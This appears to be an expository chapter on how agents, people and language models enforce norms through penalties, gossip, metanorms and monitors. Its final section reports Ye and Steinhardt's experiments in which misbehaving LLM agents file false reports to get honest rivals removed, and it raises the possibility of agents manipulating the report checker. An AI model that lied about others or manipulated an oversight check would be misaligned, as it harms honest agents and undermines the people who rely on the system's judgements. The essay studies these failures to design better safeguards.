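Groups that could both send messages and punish contributed the most. Groups that could only punish did so more than five times as often. Messages alone raised contributions at first, but the effect faded when those who ignored them went unpunished.

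The groups with punishment only contributed less from the start, though this difference could be chance. Comparing each set of groups with its own starting level accounts for this difference. After enforcement ended, the groups with only one tool contributed about 60% of their starting level, while the groups with both contributed 10% more than theirs.

This is better evidence than the simulation that a message adds something to a penalty, but it is less clear that the message adds respect for a norm. The message also specified an amount, which helped people coordinate without having to find one by trial and error. When people could also punish, the reason they mostly chose to give was that everyone would be better off, which appeals to self-interest as much as to duty.

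### When penalties become uncertain

Giardini and colleagues expected sanctioned agents to comply more reliably because they have a reason to obey that does not depend on the next penalty. Conte and Castelfranchi had made a similar prediction in 2001, comparing agents that obey norms only because of incentives with agents that obey for reasons of their own. If punishment became uncertain, they expected violations to spread quickly among the incentive-driven agents, perhaps until compliance collapsed. Among norm-driven agents, they expected compliance to fluctuate or, at worst, decline gradually.

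The closest test is a simulation by Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*. It also uses a prisoner's dilemma with penalties, and it compares three types of agent:

- **Strategic agents** know nothing about norms and learn from rewards, like the learning robot.
- **Normative agents** know the norm and the penalty, but they violate the norm whenever they put the chance of a penalty at 30% or less.
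- **Internalisers** start out as normative agents. Once the norm is salient enough and they have weighed up costs and benefits often enough, they stop calculating and simply comply.

An internaliser follows a norm without thinking, like a driver stopping at a red light. It still tracks the norm's salience, and goes back to calculating whether to comply if the salience falls too far.

When the chance of a penalty declined, the strategic agents began to defect. The normative agents also defected once they thought the chance had fallen below their threshold, although they still knew the norm. Only the internalisers kept cooperating. In one experiment, Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte made penalties impossible after step 600, by which time the internalisers had adopted the norm. Cooperation lasted longer when there were more internalisers. When there were few, the defectors around them lowered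 the norm's salience until the internalisers went back to calculating whether to cooperate.

This supports the prediction, but only for the internalisers. Knowing a norm gave the normative agents no protection, because they obeyed it to avoid the penalty. In Conte and Castelfranchi's terms, they are incentive-driven agents with better information. The result is also partly built in, since the designers chose the 30% threshold and defined internalisers as agents that stop calculating. They did not build in the finding that a norm-driven minority can lose its commitment by watching everyone else, and that finding matters more to a designer who can't control every agent in a system.

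Two related simulations gave similar results. When Andrighetto and Villatoro switched off all penalties at step 600, sanctioned agents kept complying for longer than punished ones. *Self-policing through norm internalization* (Villatoro, 2015) reports that internalisers also adapted better and cooperated more than purely self-interested agents in a simulated market with unpredictable conditions. Both models draw on the same ideas about salience and internalisation, so they are not independent confirmation.

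The Valencia experiment provides some evidence from people. Between rounds 16–20 and the final ten rounds, contributions fell by 65% in the groups that had only punished, 49% in those that had only sent messages and 37% in those that had done both. The steeper fall after punishment alone is roughly what Conte and Castelfranchi expected. However, their prediction concerned uncertain penalties, whereas enforcement in Valencia stopped altogether. The experimenters also did not sort people by motive, so the figures compare the effects of different kinds of enforcement, not the behavior of incentive-driven and norm-driven people.

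### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty may also convey a message that the enforcer did not intend. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa where parents often collected their children late, so that a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began fining parents 10 shekels, then less than three dollars, for arriving at least ten minutes late. They abolished the fine twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per centre each week.

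| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled when the centres introduced the fine and stayed high after they removed it. One of the two explanations Gneezy and Rustichini offer is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. This accounts for the continued lateness only if people go on treating something as a commodity after it becomes free again.

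The other explanation involves no norms. The parents' contract did not specify what would happen if they were late, so some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. The fine showed parents that the worst outcome was paying 10 shekels, and they still knew this after the centres abolished it. Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is correct.

The penalty robot already treats every fine as a price, so a fine cannot displace its respect for the rule, because it has none. But it could respond to what a fine reveals about the size of the penalty. Suppose overstaying is worth 6 credits, and the robot fears an even chance of losing 50. The expected loss is 25, so it leaves. If the manager then announces that the penalty is only 10, the expected loss at the same odds drops to 5, and the robot stays. A robot that respects the manager's norms could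 be affected as the parents may have been, if it took the announcement to mean that the manager was now selling extra time.

Labelling a penalty correctly may not prevent this. In their notice, the day-care centres gave the official closing time, complained that some parents had been late and called the payment a fine. That is close to a sanction in the narrow sense, yet many parents apparently saw nothing shameful in it. Whether a penalty conveys disapproval depends on both what the enforcer writes and how the recipient reads it.

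People have questioned this famous finding. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) describes a repeat of the experiment with changes that the economist Ariel Rubinstein had suggested. For instance, the managers agreed to let Rubinstein call them to ask about the experiment. Late arrivals again rose under the fine, and this time they rose significantly further after it ended. The increase was largest among families that had often been late before.

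But when other researchers later described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, the respondents said that a fine would make them come late less often, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended. They gave little sign that the fine had weakened their sense of obligation. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the parents' behavior in Haifa, but they are a good reason not to treat the effect as a general law. Gneezy and Rustichini also expected a large enough fine to deter lateness.

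Experiments with language models can vary a penalty's label while keeping its size the same. Teo gave Qwen 2.5 models a public goods game in which one token spent on a penalty took three from its target, and called the penalty a "fee", a "deduction", "points" or a "punishment". Three of the four model sizes contributed less in the final round when the penalty was called a fee than when it was called a punishment, as one might expect if a fee sounds like a price. The model with 7 billion parameters contributed more with the fee (16.0 tokens) than with the punishment (12.6), so the label had no consistent effect. Under the neutral label "deduction", the option to penalise slightly reduced contributions at every size. Only the penalty's name changed, and nobody told the violator which standard it had fallen short of, so these experiments did not test a sanction in the narrow sense.

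Paying the enforcer can also distort a penalty's message. Alam and Rai (2025), in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, found that when they paid bystanders to punish selfish players, the targets later contributed less to others. They argue that payment obscures the punisher's motive, so the penalty no longer clearly signals that the act was wrong. Köster and colleagues' berry-eating agents also earned points by punishing, and their taboos held. But when punished, those agents learned only from the points they lost, so the punisher's motive made no difference to them.

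## What enforcement requires, and who judges the enforcers

The berry-eating agents had an easy job as enforcers, because the environment changed an offender's colour and rewarded whoever fired at it. At the charger, nothing marks a robot that has overstayed. A robot in the queue has to work out what has happened, decide what to do about it, and spend its own time or credits doing it. It may also get this wrong, and then somebody may have to correct the enforcer. ("Sanction" here again means any response to a violation that is costly to the violator, with or without a message.)

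### What an enforcer has to do

In *Classifying sanctions and designing a conceptual sanctioning process model for socio-technical systems*, Nardin, Balke-Visser and colleagues (2016) divide enforcement into five functions, which one agent can perform alone or many can share. A detector notices an action that a norm covers and checks whether it breaks the norm. An evaluator decides whether to respond and how, and an executor carries out the decision. A controller records the sanction and tracks whether it works. A legislator can change the norms or the sanctions attached to them. The model also has two stores of information. One holds the official norms and the sanctions that may follow a violation. The other records what agents have actually done about past violations, so a fine that nobody collects would appear only in the first.

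Nardin and colleagues give an example in which three neighbours agree to sell their spare solar power together, because a broker pays 5 cents per kilowatt-hour if they supply at least 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month and only 2 cents otherwise. Mary neglects to have her panel serviced, it fails, and all three get the lower price. John has had good experiences with Mary, so he does not sanction her. Joseph has no such experience, so he looks at how people usually respond and tells others that she is unreliable. He can then watch whether people stop dealing with her. Nardin and colleagues criticise existing designs for artificial agents because few give the enforcer this much discretion. Many attach a fixed penalty to each norm, so an enforcer like John could not waive it.

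The table sets out the tasks for a robot waiting at the charger, with what a designer could provide to make each one easier.

| Task | What the waiting robot needs | What a designer can provide instead |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the violation | The rule and the other robot's battery level | A light on the charger that signals an overstay |
| Identify and remember the violator | A way to tell robots apart, and a memory | A visible mark on the offender, or a shared register |
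| Choose a response | An estimate of what each response would achieve, and any excuse the other robot has | A fixed penalty |
| Bear the cost | A reason to spend time or credits on enforcement | A reward for enforcers, or an official whose job it is |

The robots that nudge whoever has kept them waiting for a minute fail even at the first task. They would also nudge a robot at 60% charge, which is entitled to stay, so the rule they enforce is that no robot may keep another waiting for long. A light on the charger would solve this without giving them any beliefs. Lack of memory is harder to overcome, because a purely reactive agent can treat yesterday's offender differently from others only if it can now sense something, such as a mark, that records the offence.

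Choosing a response takes the most judgement. In psychological research that Nardin and colleagues review, the seriousness of an offence determined how severely people punished, while the offender's value as a future partner affected whether they punished at all. Language models may misjudge such cases. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) compares the reactions models expect from bystanders with the reactions people endorse. The models expected too much condemnation and intervention, especially when the people involved were not close. A model that enforced norms according to these expectations would be too quick to punish strangers.

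### Permission to sanction and a duty to do so

An enforcer that can do all this may still have no right to impose a sanction. Fornara and Colombetti (2008), in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, distinguish an obligation to sanction from an authorisation to do so. Suppose the manager authorises waiting robots to deduct ten credits from a robot that overstays. A waiting robot that doesn't deduct the credits commits no violation unless the manager has also obliged it to deduct them. A robot that deducts them without authorisation takes credits it has no right to, even though the other robot did overstay.

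Fornara and Colombetti also separate what the violator must do from what others may do. Their example is a Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer keeps lowering the price until somebody accepts it. An auctioneer who fails to lower it in time has to pay a fine, and paying clears the violation. The system that runs the auction may also announce the new price itself and lower the auctioneer's public reputation. The auctioneer owes the same fine whether or not the system uses this power, since a violator is not responsible for other agents' failure to act.

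A duty to sanction also needs enforcement. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example program in which Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she misses the deadline and is not dealing with an emergency, Bob then has two seconds to fine her. If Bob fails, the penalty is his removal from the system, but neither of the program's two norms makes anyone responsible for removing him. A designer could add a third norm, and then a fourth to enforce the third. As Fornara and Colombetti point out, the designer has to stop somewhere and accept that some violations will go unpunished.

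### Remembering cheaters and warning others

An easy way to sanction cheaters is to stop treating them well. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) tried this in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, using the food-gathering simulation in which agents that respected ownership had done badly among agents that ignored it. In the new experiments, norm followers remembered who had cheated and stopped respecting those agents' ownership of food. In a further version, neighbouring norm followers also told one another which agents they had identified as cheaters. The table gives the reported results.

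| Version | Strength, norm followers | Strength, cheaters | Attacks, norm followers | Attacks, cheaters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Own experience only | 3764 | 5973 | 1284 | 3142 |
| Shared information | 4734 | 4968 | 2031 | 2417 |

In every experiment without shared information, norm followers remained far weaker than cheaters, because each had to find out about every cheater for itself. Sharing information cut the gap in strength from 2,209 to 234. Norm followers also attacked over 50% more often, because they now knew of more agents whose food they did not have to respect.

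This required the agents only to recognize individuals, remember a list of names and exchange messages. They did not need to represent the norm itself.

Saam and Harrer argue that the norm followers were not sanctioning anyone, because the ownership rule never applied to the cheaters. They add that if anybody broke the rule, it was the norm followers, who were bound by it and took the cheaters' food anyway. The norm followers kept the rule, however, if it is stated as "respect the food of those who respect yours". The main objection still holds, because a sanction is a response to a violation. It also fits the effect of the retaliation, which could not reform the cheaters, since they were programmed with no way to start respecting ownership, and only moved some of the burden of the norm onto them.

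In Saam and Harrer's own version, the rule applies to everyone, and an enforcer gives up 4 units of strength to take 6 from an attacker. The enforcer also gains a unit of power, which increases the value of food that appears where it stands. The norm followers ended up somewhat stronger than the blind attackers they lived among, even though they gave up strength for the sanctions and for regular transfers to the whole population.

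Gossip can also leave the agents who spread it worse off. In *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, Santos and colleagues modelled agents that have to give up some of their payoff to report how others behaved. Only two norms could then sustain cooperation, and both required agents to anticipate whether their partner would report them. Nardin and colleagues also note that self-interested agents have no built-in reason to report honestly. This problem could not arise in the food-gathering simulation, because only norm followers exchanged information.

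Language-model agents can gossip in ordinary sentences. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), the agents are all self-interested and gossip through open-ended messages, which can explain the circumstances of an act where a numerical rating cannot. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) summarises that paper as finding that such gossip can sustain cooperation if each agent reads the others' messages before deciding how to act.

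### Punishing those who do not punish

As in the public goods game, sanctioning hurts the agent who does it, so each agent would rather leave it to the others. Axelrod studied this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986) by simulating a game with 20 players. Each player gets four chances to cheat, as a student might on an exam. A player who cheats gains 3 points, and every other player loses 1. Any player who sees the cheating may punish it, which takes 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher.

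Before each decision, a player knows the chance *S* that any given player would see it cheat. It cheats if *S* is lower than its boldness. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a player it has seen cheat. After each generation, the more successful players leave more copies of themselves, with occasional mutations.

Boldness fell first, because cheaters lost points when vengeful players punished them. Vengefulness fell next, because punishers also lost points and gained nothing in return. Players could then be bold again, since hardly anyone was left to punish them. After 100 generations, two of the five runs had a lot of cheating and almost no punishment, two had little of either, and only one had kept a moderate level of vengefulness.

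Axelrod then added a metanorm, which lets players also punish anyone who saw a cheat and did nothing. His examples include the American sanctions of 1982 against foreign companies that defied a ban on selling parts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Metanorms can also protect terrible norms. In 1930, when a mob in Texas burned down a courthouse to kill a Black prisoner inside, someone knocked a man down with a bottle for calling the fire a shame.

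With the metanorm, vengefulness rose, boldness fell and the norm against cheating held in all five runs. A rough calculation explains why. Suppose all the other players always punish, and one player sees someone cheat. If the player punishes the cheat, it loses 2 points. If it does nothing, each of the 18 players other than these two has a chance *S* of noticing and taking 9 points from it. The expected loss is 18 × 9 × *S* = 162*S*, so the player loses less by punishing whenever *S* is above about 1.2%.

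Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, doubted that anyone would punish a passive bystander as harshly as a cheat. People may grumble at a colleague who is late for a meeting, but they seldom grumble at the others for not complaining. When Galan and Izquierdo cut both the metapunishment and the points lost in imposing it to a tenth, the norm quickly collapsed. In the calculation above, the bystander's expected loss drops to 16.2*S*, so punishing is worthwhile only if *S* is above 12%. But a cheat whom all 19 others would punish expects to lose 171*S*, which exceeds the 3 points gained once *S* is above about 1.8%. Such a cheat therefore gains only when *S* is too low for punishing to be worthwhile.

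Galan and Izquierdo ran the game 1,000 times with Axelrod's own numbers, each time for a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed in the long run. When cheating is very rare and hard to see, bystanders who ignore it are rarely caught, and vengefulness drifts down until cheating is worthwhile again. Raising the reward for cheating from 3 to 10 actually made the norm more stable, because players cheated a little more often and so gave enforcers regular occasions to punish.

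Both versions assume that a player is equally ready to punish bystanders and cheats. Without this link, players who punished cheats but ignored bystanders would score higher than those who punished both, and the metanorm would fade. Axelrod guessed that anger at cheats and anger at bystanders go together in people, but he called the idea speculative.

Groups can support enforcement in other ways. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) mentions societies that let punishers take resources from those they punish, and groups whose members contribute in advance to a central fund for fines. An agent that punishes justly may also gain a good reputation, which brings it better partners.

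That last solution requires others to judge whether a punishment was just, and groups can condemn even those who punish cheating. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (2024) describes GPT-4 agents that played Axelrod's original game and could discuss it. When almost everyone cheated, agents that punished cheating were themselves punished, because the others saw them as disrupting order. Anagnou and Salge report that language-model agents can also develop the opposite metanorm, the kind Axelrod described, and punish those who fail to punish.

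### The regress of sanctions

Axelrod defined a norm by behaviour: it exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and others often punish them when they do not. Rodger Kibble, a computer scientist, objects to this definition in a paper in the proceedings *Social Coordination* (Verhagen, Noriega and colleagues, 2013). He draws on the philosophers Robert Brandom and Joseph Rouse. The argument runs roughly as follows:

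1. A norm exists only if people sanction those who break it.
2. People can sanction rightly or wrongly. They may pick the wrong person, impose too much or have no authority.
3. There must therefore be a norm about sanctioning.
4. By step 1, this norm exists only if people sanction those who sanction wrongly, which they can again do rightly or wrongly, and so on without end.

Brandom's regress concerns what makes a punishment correct, and it would arise even if punishers lost nothing by punishing. Axelrod tried to solve a different problem. He asked why anybody would bother to punish, and a large enough reward would be a sufficient reason.

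An observer who tries to learn norms by looking for sanctions can also find them hard to recognise, because many do no harm in themselves. A driver sounds the horn, or a listener who suspects a lie asks, "Are you sure about that?" A customer who leaves no tip may be breaking a norm or penalising bad service. Kibble raises this problem with the algorithm that learned to tip by watching waiters yell. It recognised yelling as a sanction from the start and had only a handful of acts to consider, so it began with part of the knowledge it was supposed to acquire.

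Written rules do not remove the difficulty, because a rule binds only agents that already accept a norm of obeying whoever issued it. One ruler also cannot watch everybody all the time, so the authority has to be a group, and its members need norms for dealing with one another.

The regress is a problem only for theories that try to explain by sanctions alone why an act is right or wrong. Researchers who want to know why a pattern of behaviour persists can ignore step 2, because they don't need to decide whether, for example, animals that shun an odd neighbour are right to do so.

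### Ways to end the regress

One reply, which Kibble takes from the philosopher Joseph Heath, replaces the endless chain with two agents that hold each other to account. Suppose a waiting robot sounds its horn. The robot at the charger answers that it is carrying urgent medicine, and the waiting robot either accepts this or explains why the reason isn't good enough. Each can object to the other's last move, so they don't need a third robot to judge the second.

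Kibble finds this a little unrealistic, since people tend to get angry when a stranger tells them off for parking on the pavement, and somebody else then has to settle the matter. The reply also requires a lot of the agents, which must be able to give and assess reasons. And two agents can agree on something that wrongs a third. For example, two robots might excuse each other's overstays while the rest of the queue waits.

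Kibble suggests that sanctions become less likely and less severe at each level, until one can disregard them. If an overstay costs 10 credits, a wrongful penalty for overstaying costs 1 and a failure to correct that costs 0.1, the penalties at all levels add up to little more than 11 credits. Social life seems to work somewhat like this. The philosopher Jon Elster, whom Kibble cites, doubts that third or fourth parties would start punishing people for not punishing.

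But this is the same reduction by a factor of ten that made Axelrod's norm collapse. If sanctions against negligent enforcers are too small to matter, they cannot keep the enforcers at work. Shrinking sanctions can therefore stop the regress only among agents that have some other reason to enforce, such as a salary or their own acceptance of the norm. They also do not explain what makes a sanction correct.

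In an artificial system, the designer can build a monitor that ends the chain of enforcers. Kibble accepts that this is plausible where one program can watch all the others. Fornara and Colombetti make the system itself a "special agent" that makes no decisions of its own and only follows specifications fixed before the agents start to interact. Barring software failures, the agents can be sure that it will punish certain violations.

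Nobody needs to sanction such a monitor, because it cannot choose to neglect its work. If it fines the wrong robot, an engineer has to repair it. On Castelfranchi's account, it has no obligation to enforce the rule, for the same reason that the wired robot has no obligation to leave. The norms for correct sanctioning are the designer's, and other people can criticise the designer for them. This is good enough for running a fleet of robots, but it does not explain how norms could arise in a group that started with none. Kibble asks simulation builders to state openly which norms they have put in. Such a monitor also brings back the main drawback of regimentation, because it can make only the exceptions that somebody foresaw.

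### Language models that report one another

Large systems often rely on their members to report violations, which gives every member some power over the others. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested how language-model agents use this power in three simulated environments. Marketing agents compete for the votes of social media users in one, chatbots compete to give the answer users prefer in another, and fishing companies share a lake whose fish stock can collapse in the third. The agents receive written rules adapted from real policies, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and may report one another over 15 rounds.

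Ye and Steinhardt set up half of the agents to behave well. They made the other half misbehave, either by training them further on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these environments, or by instructing them to win aggressively. Some of the instructions also encouraged misuse of the reports.

In the simplest version, the system removes every reported agent. The marketing agents and chatbots with the bad training filed many false reports against competitors, though nobody had trained or told them to. As a result, the system removed agents that followed the rules almost as fast as agents that broke them. At the lake, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to what the reporter gains. A marketing agent benefits from the removal of any rival, whereas a fishing company benefits most from the removal of those that overfish. Agents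 with aggressive instructions did not adapt to this difference, and their false reports at the lake led the system to remove most of the agents within three rounds.

An obvious remedy is to have a small language model check each report before the system acts on it. This helped in every setting, but a false reporter still faced no penalty and could try again in the next round. Removing any agent whose report fails the check solves that problem, but it can also remove honest agents, because both they and the checker sometimes make mistakes.

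Ye and Steinhardt therefore tracked each reporter's reliability. If the checker has confirmed *v* of an agent's reports and rejected *f*, the agent's reliability is

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reliability score of 2/3. When several agents report the same target, the system adds up their scores and checks the case once the total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs others to report the same target.

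An agent could still protect its standing by mixing false reports with accurate ones. The final version prevents this by replacing *f* with *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*), so each false report counts for more than the one before. The table shows the reliability of an agent that files equal numbers of accurate and false reports when *k* = 3.

| Reports so far | All reports count equally | False reports count triple | False reports count triple and escalate |
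|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 accurate, 4 false | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 20 accurate, 20 false | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Without escalation, the agent's reliability settles at a fixed level however many lies it tells. With escalation, it keeps falling.

Ye and Steinhardt scored each system by how well it removed rule-breakers while sparing the rest. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. These are the results for agents with the bad training:

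| What the system does with a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Removes the accused | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Checks it, and removes the reporter if it fails | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Tracks reliability, all reports equal | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Tracks reliability, with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Escalating penalties worked best among the marketing agents and chatbots. At the lake, where most reports were accurate, the milder version did much better. Removing false reporters worked best against agents explicitly instructed to abuse the reports, but among the badly trained chatbots it was worse than chance. Across the 12 combinations of environment and misbehaviour, the escalating version came first or second in 11 and never scored below 1.77. In 8 of the 12, it also needed less checking than the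 system that checked every report. A designer who does not know what kind of agents will join has good reason to choose it.

The reliability score is a workable way to judge the enforcers, but it depends entirely on the checker. If the checker wrongly rejects an honest report, the reporter loses influence. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent might try to manipulate the checker directly, which their experiments did not cover. The checker reads only the accused agent's recent actions and the reporter's justification. The accused cannot reply, so the system would remove an agent even if it had a good reason for breaking the rule.
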